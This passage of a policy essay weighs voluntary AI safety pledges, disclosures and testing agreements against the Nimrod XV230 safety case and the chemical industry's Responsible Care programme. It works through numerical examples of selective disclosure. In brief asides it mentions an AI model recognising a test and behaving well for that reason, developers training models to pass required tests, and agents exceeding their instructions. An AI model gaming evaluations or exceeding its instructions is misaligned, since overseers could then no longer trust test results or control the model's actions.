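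A pledge that displaces a law does harm only if the law would have achieved more. Suppose companies would take 50% of the precautions they should without any prompting, 60% under a pledge and 90% under a law, and that a law has an even chance of passing. Without a pledge, the expected share is 70%. With a pledge that leaves the chance of a law unchanged, it is 75%. If the pledge cuts the chance of a law from 50% to 33%, the expected share falls back to 70%, and any larger cut makes the pledge harmful. If companies promise only what they already do, any cut at all makes it harmful. The missing baseline in Wang and colleagues' study is therefore a serious gap.

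### Pledges as templates for law

Defenders of pledges can argue that voluntary practice shows legislators what is feasible, and that companies find it hard to oppose a law that requires what they have already promised. The texts partly support this argument. The 2023 commitments were to last until regulation replaced them, and the Accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

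In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that his White House said built on the voluntary commitments. Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office in 2025 but left the commitments in place.

California's disclosure law made several voluntary practices mandatory, such as publishing a safety framework. It also requires large developers to describe in that framework how they secure unreleased model weights. The companies had scored worst on their 2023 commitment to secure those weights, so the law did more than codify what the industry already did. But like the pledges, it does not set a level of risk that a model must not exceed.

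New York has also passed a law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has one too, which Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* called relatively strong in June 2026. OpenAI was then urging Congress to build on such state laws, and Semafor expected a House draft to reflect standards from all three states. So the 2023 pledges didn't prevent legislation. They may have encouraged it, or the states may have acted because the federal government hadn't.

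Congress, which saw the companies make their pledges to the US government, has passed no comparable law. The pledges may have displaced legislation, but Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies, and a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has also stalled repeatedly. The companies' lobbying is mixed evidence too. Semafor reported that they hoped Trump's voluntary order of June 2026 would strengthen their case for a federal law, partly because they wanted relief from the patchwork of state rules. Depending on its contents, such a law could be modeled on the voluntary order and displace stronger state rules.

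That order asked developers to share new models with the government for a 30-day review before release, and OpenAI was already recommending to Congress that such reviews become mandatory.

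## The Nimrod safety case: a required document that gave false assurance

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. Six minutes after the first warning, it exploded at about 3,000 feet, and all 14 people on board died. The fire started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had completed a safety case for the Nimrod, as its rules required, that presented the aircraft as safe.

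The defence secretary asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to find out what had gone wrong. He spent two years on the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he recalled that the government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations.

### Who wrote the document and who checked it

Rules introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, so that engineers would find catastrophic hazards before they caused an accident. Work on the Nimrod safety case had already begun in April 2001, so the rules can't be the only reason for it, although the MOD may have started early because it knew they were coming. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

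BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team did the third, deciding how serious the remaining hazards were. The defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which blames all three organisations. Haddon-Cave singled out ten people: three from BAE, three from the project team, two from QinetiQ and two former heads of the MOD's logistics organisation.

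### The belief that the aircraft was safe anyway

Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption fatally undermined the safety case because it led them to treat the work as paperwork.

Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because a fleet with a 2% chance of a fatal fire each year still has about a 55% chance of going 30 years without one. Much of the record also didn't apply, because it predated the permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment, which the manufacturer fitted only in about 1989. An overflow during air-to-air refuelling was the most likely source of the fuel that burned. The RAF then flew the aircraft much harder from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq.

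The Nimrod's safety record was also imperfect. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the MOD set up after the review, lists three earlier Nimrod losses. In one, the crew ditched after a fuel tank was punctured and they could not put out the fire. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

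### Hazard H73

The hazard that mattered was a duct carrying air at about 400 degrees through a compartment next to a fuel tank. The compartment also contained couplings that joined fuel pipes, and any fuel that touched an exposed part of the duct could ignite. Army Technology reported that the former leader of the MOD's project team called this arrangement a "fundamental design flaw" at the inquest. BAE listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73.

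The Military Aviation Authority compares several claims in the safety case with the real aircraft.

| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| Crews used the duct only when starting the engines | They used it routinely in flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
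| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The people who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, had helped to write the safety case.

BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and some, including H73, were both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. According to the Campaign Against Arms Trade's *BAE Chairman dismisses Nimrod Review conclusions* (2009), the chairman later played down the review by pointing out that it had interviewed only 19 of the company's officials. However many officials it interviewed, BAE's own reports had left those hazards open.

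The MOD team could have found the gaps by reading those reports carefully, but it put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and accepted the work. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the key meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes the handover as a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. QinetiQ's signature looked like an independent check, but it was no evidence that the reports were sound, because QinetiQ would have signed whatever they contained.

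The MOD team then rated H73 as "tolerable". It never considered how fuel could enter the compartment from outside. During refuelling, a valve further forward could expel fuel, which could run back along the fuselage and seep in through the joints. Earlier flights had shown that this could happen, and Haddon-Cave judged it the most likely cause of the fire, ahead of a leaking coupling.

If Haddon-Cave was right, the valve and the duct were both working as designed, so no inspection for broken parts would have revealed the danger. Finding it required someone to consider how working parts could combine to cause a fire, which is the job of a safety case. He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash.

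### Who was reassured

The false assurance didn't reach the crews. Few people at Kinloss knew the safety case existed, and the full version was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE site. It reassured officials who already thought the aircraft was safe, so it may not have made them much more confident. Its main effect was probably to turn their assumption into an official finding that nobody had a reason to reopen. The Military Aviation Authority similarly says that belief in the nonexistent fire suppression system could have discouraged anyone from thinking harder about a fire.

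### What came from the duty and what came from incentives

The duty to write a safety case partly explains why the Nimrod one gave false assurance, because officials can satisfy such a duty with a bad document. Early MOD guidance defined a safety case as a "set of documentation", wording that the Military Aviation Authority now criticises for confusing the argument with the document that records it.

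The duty also covered aircraft designed decades earlier. Tim Kelly of the University of York calls one likely result the "apologetic safety case". When a redesign is too expensive, the writers assemble whatever evidence they have and explain why each flaw is acceptable. The Nimrod's replacement was running late, so grounding or rebuilding the fleet would have been especially awkward.

Railways had the same problems. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, which reported in 2001, heard that safety cases had become bureaucratic, that outside consultants wrote them badly, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. These warnings came just as BAE was starting work on the Nimrod safety case.

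Incentives explain better than rules why BAE concealed open hazards and QinetiQ signed off reports it hadn't read, since no rule told them to. BAE was assessing a design that it and its predecessor companies had produced, and it presumably wanted its customer to accept the work. According to the review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the MOD's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20% within about five years. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that before the cuts, people who wanted promotion had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be "on top of" their budgets.

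People seem to have sincerely believed that the aircraft was safe, a belief that came from neither the duty nor the incentives. This probably made it easier for them to cut corners without feeling that they were risking anyone's life.

### Which of these causes a voluntary document shares

Companies don't write voluntary documents to comply with a rule, though they may write them only for publicity. AI developers also know their own products. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be "home-grown", and Anthropic's staff write the company's risk reports themselves.

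The more serious causes of the Nimrod safety case's failure also apply to AI developers. A developer usually starts from the belief that the model it plans to sell is safe enough, and it has more money at stake in that conclusion than BAE did. It also decides whether its own argument is good enough, whereas BAE had a customer who was supposed to check. Reviewers can do better than QinetiQ, as METR did with Anthropic's pilot report, but that depended on METR's diligence and Anthropic's willingness to answer.

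Voluntary AI documents have the advantage of being published. If BAE had had to publish its list of hazards, a journalist could have counted the open ones. But a company that chooses what to publish can leave out its unresolved problems, as BAE did when it briefed its customer.

### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the problem is the safety case itself. Engineers were debating her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) well before its official publication date. She summarised her argument on a mailing list for safety specialists.

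Leveson's main point is about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and may stop after finding enough, while someone who has to work out how it could kill people will look for different things. Reviewers have the same problem, because a finished argument leads them to follow the author's reasoning. Leveson wrote that most of the published safety cases she had seen were wrong. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) observes that her criticisms echo those of Haddon-Cave, who had also called safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies.

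Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on past accidents. For the Nimrod, such a rule might have forbidden hot ducts in compartments with fuel couplings. An inspector could have enforced it by looking at the aircraft instead of judging a long argument. Leveson points out that few regulators have the expertise to evaluate every argument individually.

In the same discussion, Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asked why confirmation bias didn't cripple civil aviation (*NYTimes*, 2014). Regulators there delegate some approvals to engineers who are often close to the manufacturers. The challenge is fair, but those engineers check designs against detailed rules, which leaves them less room to persuade themselves of a conclusion. A participant in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) accepted that safety case regimes might produce more false conclusions but objected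 to calling the cause confirmation bias.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases and reject some criticisms of them, such as the claim that engineers write them only once a system is finished, but they take confirmation bias seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and says researchers have shown that writing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

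Both sides agree that somebody has to challenge the argument. The writer of another message in the mailing-list debate, headed *NYTimes*, suggests that they disagree largely about how much challenge is needed. This writer thinks every method of assurance needs strong review, whereas Leveson thinks strong prescriptive rules reduce the effort. Kelly lists, as a common mistake, having people with the skills to write a safety case but nobody with the skills to challenge one.

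Leveson's alternative is harder to apply to AI. Prescriptive rules record what engineers have learned from accidents, and they tend to fall behind when a technology changes quickly, which is partly why Britain moved away from them in the 1970s. Nobody yet has a list of precautions known to make an advanced AI model safe. Her criticism of the arguments still applies in full, and a developer with no proven rules to follow needs hostile reviewers even more.

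Haddon-Cave did not share her conclusion. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* states that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the crash, but Haddon-Cave blamed how people had used this one. He called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the MOD keep them, write them in-house and rename them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. Anthropic chose the name "risk report" for similar reasons.

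### Evidence that safety cases work

There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge this. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) reviewed the field for NASA, using the broader term "assurance cases". They described twelve uses across several industries and surveyed methods for evaluating such cases. Examples like these can show how engineers use the technique, but measuring its effect would require a comparison with similar systems that didn't have it. According to *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, another report for NASA, ordinary standards mostly specify the evidence that engineers must produce, while an assurance case also requires an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the conclusion. Whether writing down the argument improves people's reasoning is a separate question.

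Most of the statistics in the dispute come from offshore oil. Britain began requiring offshore safety cases in 1992, after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, Zotov (2021) says that major accidents have since stopped recurring in the North Sea. But Leveson claimed that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson questioned her claim in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*.

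Zotov's comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. If disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha happened at random about once every 20 years, there would be about a 23% chance of going 29 years without one. The disaster also led to many other changes in the industry. Leveson's comparison has a similar weakness, because regulators tend to demand safety cases where the work is already dangerous.

The evidence about the quality of the documents is better. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has reviewed many safety cases as a regulator. The weak ones made assertions instead of arguments, left assumptions unstated and included major hazards that nobody had studied. Reviewing can therefore catch bad safety cases, though these findings don't show how many the regulator missed.

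The cost of a safety case also matters if its benefit is uncertain. A second Nimrod safety case cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

### What a mandate adds

The rules failed to protect XV230's crew, but they belonged to a system with powers that outsiders lack over voluntary AI documents, including the power to hold particular people responsible. Haddon-Cave complained that responsibility in the MOD had become so diluted that it was hard to tell who was accountable for what, but he could still name the people involved because they held official roles with defined duties. By March 2011, RAF investigators had been examining the conduct of two of the officers for more than a year, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *An RAF officer faces court martial over Nimrod deaths* (2011).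 Today the Military Aviation Authority requires whoever is accountable for the risk to life from an aircraft to show how they manage that risk. Anthropic also names the officers who approve its risk reports, but they answer to the company.

The MOD's team also had the power to refuse BAE's work, and MOD (2007) describes safety cases as submissions to authorities that issue safety approvals. This power made no difference in 2004 because the people who held it didn't read the reports. They also belonged to the organisation that flew the aircraft and wanted to save money. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended an independent regulator, and the Military Aviation Authority now regulates every aircraft on the British military register, though its powers still come from the defence secretary. When METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, the model had already been on sale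 for three months.

Finally, the MOD could open its files to an investigator. The defence secretary ordered the inquiry after 14 deaths in an aircraft the government owned, not because of the safety case rules. But the safety case process had left a written record of the hazards, so Haddon-Cave could find hazard H73, see that BAE had left it open, and trace who had later called it tolerable. After an AI disaster, an investigator would need a company's consent or a legal power to see its unpublished files, such as Anthropic's answers to METR's checklist.

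## Responsible Care: a voluntary safety programme whose results were measured

The Nimrod inquiry explained one failure in detail, but a single crash can't show how often such assurance fails. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, covered hundreds of American plants, and researchers have compared them statistically with plants outside the programme.

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Polls for the chemical industry found that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to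 restore its own reputation. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, observes that these codes have emerged in industries that citizens and officials consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

### What members promised

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

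American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices in areas such as plant safety, pollution and emergency planning with neighbours. The codes specified activities but let firms set their own targets. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

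Each company assessed its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership, but by 2000 it had never expelled one for failing to follow the codes, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another.

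Supporters of such programmes had reasons to think they could work without penalties. Chief executives might be embarrassed at the association's meetings if they lagged behind their peers, managers might come to feel responsible for the surrounding community, and firms could teach one another cheap ways to cut waste. Sceptics expected companies to join for the good publicity and do very little.

### Which firms joined and how fast they improved

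King and Lenox could test these predictions because American law requires factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Responsible Care's members included 130 of these firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, using the size of spill that triggers an official report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in its branch of the industry would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level, so that large plants did not score badly merely because of their size.

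The firms that joined were larger, more specialised in chemicals and better known than the rest. They also tended to operate in more polluting sectors, and their plants emitted more than their size and sector would predict. Members might have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did, which could explain part of the difference in emissions.

The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members did not lead the reduction. Firms outside the programme improved about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at roughly the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have focused public attention on the firms that stayed out. If so, the programme did some good that a comparison between members and non-members would not show.

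### Separating the effect of joining from who joined

Members might have improved slowly because of the programme, or because the firms that joined had old and dirty technology. King and Lenox first allowed for measurable differences between firms, such as size and past emissions, and found that members still improved significantly more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox then used fixed effects, a method that compares each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, so that permanent differences between firms cancel out. The members' disadvantage was no longer statistically significant. But this test is imprecise because it depends on the few firms that changed status. The estimated disadvantage grew from 0.045 to 0.070 on the researchers' scale in the comparison of whole firms, and shrank from 0.021 to 0.009 in the comparison of individual plants. They were therefore cautious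 about saying that the programme slowed its members down, and more confident that it didn't speed them up.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve the problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that make a firm more likely to join but don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, if local regulation forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too. New Jersey's rules shouldn't otherwise affect emissions in Louisiana, so any effect they have there probably comes from membership. The method fails if cleaner techniques spread from one plant to the other, and statistical checks can't completely rule that out.

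Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so joining would have cancelled three to four years of progress.

That figure is open to doubt because an earlier version of the work, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no significant average effect. It also found that most of the gap between members and non-members disappeared after correcting for which firms joined, which is consistent with the programme attracting firms that had trouble cutting pollution. None of these studies found that joining made plants cleaner, and it is still uncertain whether joining made them dirtier.

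### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a more favourable result for accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) followed 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%.

The size of this effect also depends on the method. Matching each member plant with similar non-member plants instead reduced the estimate by more than three quarters, to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe, so it isn't clearly the better method, but such a large drop is a reason for caution. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

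Responsible Care may well have prevented accidents without reducing pollution. The industry created it in response to Bhopal, so managers may have taken the safety code more seriously than the pollution code. An explosion also destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, whereas routine emissions mostly harm other people. The programme seems to have worked best where firms already had strong reasons to follow its advice.

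### What certification added

In 1996 the association began offering members an optional peer review, which was not an audit and did not measure emissions or look for breaches of the law. In 2002 it announced a larger overhaul. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations by then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. The new rules required accredited outside auditors to visit each member's headquarters and some of its plants. The scheme began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

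When Lenox presented his findings again in 2002, an industry representative cited the new outside checks (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). The reply was reasonable, because the damaging studies covered the years before the checks. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) later compared 821 plants before and after certification and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants, though it could have missed a modest improvement because serious accidents are uncommon.

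The auditors certified that a company had a system for setting, checking and meeting environmental goals, not that its emissions were low. A heavily polluting firm with well-kept procedures could earn an accurate certificate. The 2026 White House Accord has the same weakness, because its auditors check that a company's controls operate as the company intended.

### Why poor performers gain most from a lax programme

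Suppose the public credit for belonging to a programme is worth $5 million a year to any firm, and dues and paperwork cost $1 million. Every firm gains by joining, so membership is not evidence of how a firm behaves. If the programme also enforced a pollution limit that clean firms already met but a dirty firm could meet only by spending $10 million, the dirty firm would stay out, and membership would be good evidence that a firm was clean.

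Without such a limit, the credit is probably more useful to the dirty firm. King and Lenox explain that activists, regulators and lawyers are more likely to pursue poor performers, so these firms have more use for protection. After an accident, a member can argue that it followed accepted industry practice. Suppose that 60% of dirty firms join and only 40% of clean ones do. An outsider who thought a firm equally likely to be clean or dirty should become only 40% sure that it is clean when she learns that it is a member, but the programme's public image would encourage her to become more confident in the firm.

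Officials seem to have given this kind of credit. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members of Responsible Care received fewer planned inspections from the federal workplace safety agency than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Inspectors may have been right to relax about accidents if membership prevented them, but they would have been wrong to take membership as a sign of good environmental management.

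In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms more after a major industry crisis, and less once the self-regulatory programme existed. A trade association can protect the industry's shared reputation by reducing the problem or by improving how people see it, and the second may be cheaper.

The evidence that dirtier firms do the least after joining is weaker than the evidence that they have the strongest reason to join. They also have the most to learn from their peers. In the earlier version of their paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that cleaner member plants were more likely to get worse, while some of the dirtiest may have improved. Zhang and Khanna (2020), in *Public Pressure and the Heterogeneous Effects of Voluntary Pollution Abatement*, found something similar in the EPA's 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme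 for cutting 17 toxic chemicals. Among firms that joined in the first year, those with lower emissions polluted 113% more than they would have outside the programme, and those with higher emissions polluted 55% less. The paper is preliminary, and the free-riding did not appear when they included firms that joined later.

Large, well-known companies such as Du Pont also had a legitimate reason to join. The industry's bad name hurts them so much that they may gain from raising standards even if other firms contribute nothing. Responsible Care therefore gave the same label to some of the firms with the most to lose from the industry's bad name and some of those with the most to hide.

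### How far the comparison with AI goes

Outsiders could judge Responsible Care only because a separate law required every large plant to report its emissions in pounds, whether or not the plant belonged to the programme. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them, because developers have no comparable duty to publish a standard figure that outsiders could track from year to year. An outside test that measures how often each model complies with dangerous requests could partly fill this gap, as could counts of incidents in which agents exceed their instructions.

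Such figures would be less informative about catastrophes. Even in an industry with thousands of plants, King and Lenox did not use accidents to measure performance, because accidents are too rare to reveal much about a firm. There are far fewer AI companies to observe. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a voluntary programme would halve it. Over ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 61% without the programme and 78% with it. Someone who was initially 50% confident that the programme halves the risk should therefore be only 56% confident after a decade without a catastrophe.

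The small number of companies should also discourage free-riding. Zhang and Khanna argue that fewer participants will free-ride if the public scrutinises them more closely, because they risk a reputation for greenwashing. Much of the public couldn't tell one chemical firm from another, while OpenAI and Google are household names, and researchers have already scored each signatory of the 2023 White House commitments. King and Lenox say that a programme hides poor performers only as long as outsiders find it very hard to evaluate each member. But even well-known AI developers can be hard to evaluate, because they still decide much of what outsiders can see of their safeguards.

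Which firms choose to join probably matters less for AI, since all five leading American developers have joined the government's testing programme and there are no comparable firms outside it. This also means nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on these agreements, because there is no comparison group. Firms could still adopt the form of the programme and skip the effort, which is the other danger King and Lenox describe.

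The nuclear industry may be closer in size to the AI industry. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox attribute the difference from Responsible Care partly to the small number of nuclear companies and the weak competition between them. The AI industry also has few developers, but they compete fiercely.

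The nuclear institute could also turn to a regulator. It twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to detect poor performance and are independent enough to punish it. In the United States, government testers and non-profits such as METR can sometimes detect a problem in an AI model, but they have no power to make the developer withdraw the model.

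## What outsiders can infer and what they do infer

Outsiders have nothing like the chemical plants' emissions reports for AI models, so they have to judge a model from what developers and testers choose to tell them. How much they can validly infer depends on who made that choice, whose name was attached to the findings, and what would have happened if the findings had been bad.

### The eight cases compared

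| Case | Who chose what to publish | Whose name outsiders saw | Could a result have stopped anything? | What followed bad findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | The center, under White House instructions in 2026 | The US government's and the developer's | Only if the developer decided to act | Companies reported fixing some flaws, and the center published almost nothing about American models |
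| UK institute's tests | The institute, which publishes a selection | The institute's | Only if the developer decided to act | The institute published some of them, including its own mistakes |
| Model reports | The developer | The developer's | Only if the developer decided to act | OpenAI rated o3 below its "high" risk level despite worrying scores, then treated ChatGPT Agent as "high" |
| Outside evaluators | The developer in its report, the evaluator in its own | The evaluator's | Only if the developer decided to act | OpenAI left some out, and the evaluators published them separately |
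| Safety case sketches and risk reports | The developer, though METR could publish its reviews | The developer's and sometimes METR's | Only if the developer decided to act | Anthropic revised its pilot report after METR's objections |
| White House pledges | Each company | The president's | No | Researchers published low scores, and nobody could impose a penalty |
| Nimrod safety case | BAE and the MOD, which kept it internal | BAE's and QinetiQ's, seen by officials | Yes, the MOD could refuse the document | The MOD team rated the fire hazard "tolerable" |
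| Responsible Care | Each firm, except for emissions | The trade association's | The association could expel members but by 2000 never had | The association later required outside audits, which had no discernible effect on emissions |

The Nimrod safety case is the only one of the eight that an outside customer could have rejected, and the customer accepted it. In every AI case, the developer decided what a bad result meant for its own product. Developers sometimes acted on bad results, but an outsider couldn't have known in advance that they would.

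Bad news reached the public most often when someone other than the developer controlled publication. The UK institute, SecureBio and METR could publish findings the developer would have preferred to leave out, and American law made the chemical plants' emissions public. Outside control isn't always enough, because the White House could tell the US center to stop.

The most prominent endorsements came with little or no checking. Two presidents lent their names to pledges that nobody was responsible for checking, while METR, which is far less well known, got Anthropic to correct its account of its own training.

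### One clean test, or the best of five

Suppose again that a reader starts at even odds that a model is safe, and that a test comes out clean 90% of the time for safe models and 50% of the time for unsafe ones. If the developer announces in advance that it will run the test once and publish the result, a clean result should make her 64% confident that the model is safe.

Another developer runs five such tests, each independent of the others, and publishes one clean result. A safe model will almost certainly produce at least one. An unsafe model will too unless it fails all five, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so its developer will have a clean result to publish about 97% of the time. The reader should be only 51% confident that the model is safe, because she would probably have read the same result about an unsafe one.

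| What the reader learns | Justified confidence that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| One test, announced in advance, was clean | 64% |
| The developer picked one clean result from five tests | 51% |
| The developer announced five tests in advance and all were clean | 95% |
| The developer announced five tests in advance and only one was clean | 0.3% |

If the second developer mentions only the clean test, the reader will naturally treat it as a single test and become 64% confident. Thirteen of those percentage points are unearned, even though the developer said nothing false. The last two rows show that the four missing results could have made her nearly sure that the model was safe or nearly sure that it wasn't.

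In practice, an outsider rarely knows how many tests a developer ran. If half of developers run one test and publish it only when it is clean, and the other half run five and publish a clean one if there is one, a published clean result should make the outsider about 56% confident.

The example assumes the tests are independent, but real tests overlap. A model that recognises a test might behave well in all five for the same reason. If the tests overlapped completely, five clean results would give no more evidence than one, and choosing which ones to publish would do no harm. More overlap therefore reduces the damage from selective disclosure, but it also makes a long list of clean results weaker evidence.

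### An announcement that comes whatever the result

The sentence "the institute tested our model before release" is true whatever the testers found, so it shows only that the developer was willing to let them in. If 90% of developers with safe models would agree to a test and 60% of those with unsafe models would, a reader who thought the model was 50% likely to be safe can raise that to 60%. Even that small gain disappears once every leading developer has a testing agreement.

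A pass or fail criterion would make the announcement more informative without changing the test. Suppose the developer has to hold back any model that fails the test described above. Now 90% of safe models and 50% of unsafe ones are released with the announcement, and the reader can be 64% confident that a released model is safe. If she suspects that the developer would ignore its own rule half the time, those figures become 95% and 75%, and she should be 56% confident. That suspicion would be reasonable, because Anthropic has already replaced a threshold just as a model approached it.

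She would learn as much from a commitment to publish every result as from a criterion. She would be 64% confident after a clean result and 17% confident after any other. Publication wouldn't protect the public as a criterion does, because the model might still go on sale. But the UK institute, which has no power to stop a release, could give readers evidence by publishing the results of a fixed set of tests for every model it examines.

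### A document that everyone must file

While model reports are voluntary, a developer's decision to publish one is evidence about whether its model is safe. If 80% of developers with safe models publish a report and 50% of those with unsafe models do, the existence of a report should raise a reader's confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 62%, and the lack of one should lower it to 29%. Once a law requires everyone to file, the existence of a report no longer helps distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and the reader's confidence stays at 50% until she reads the report.

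A reader who got used to thinking better of companies that publish, and keeps doing so after the law takes effect, will be 12 percentage points too confident even if the reports are as good as before. If she also assumes that an official has checked them, the error will be larger.

How much an outsider learns from a mandatory report depends on what the law requires companies to include. If a summary in the company's own words is enough, nearly every company will be able to write a reassuring one, and the outsider will learn little. If the law requires the result of a specific test, she learns as much as she would from a test announced in advance, and companies that would have stayed silent have to report too. California's law is closer to the first kind, though its ban on false statements gives the summaries some value.

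*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) summarises research on voluntary and mandatory disclosure in other markets. When nutrition labels were optional, sellers of good food products used them and sellers of bad ones often didn't. Mandatory labels made the bad attributes visible and changed what people bought. Prominent hygiene grades in restaurants improved kitchens and drew customers to the cleaner ones.

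But required figures can distort behaviour. Public report cards on healthcare influenced patients' choices, but they also led to risk selection, in which providers favour patients who are likely to make their results look good. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do well on the required test. Erlei and colleagues also point out that most of this evidence comes from fairly simple products. A restaurant inspector knows what a dirty kitchen looks like, but experts still disagree about which tests would show that an advanced AI model is dangerous.

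### Why silence rarely counts as bad news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a theory implying that a disclosure law may be unnecessary. If buyers treat a seller's silence as bad news, sellers will disclose everything voluntarily.

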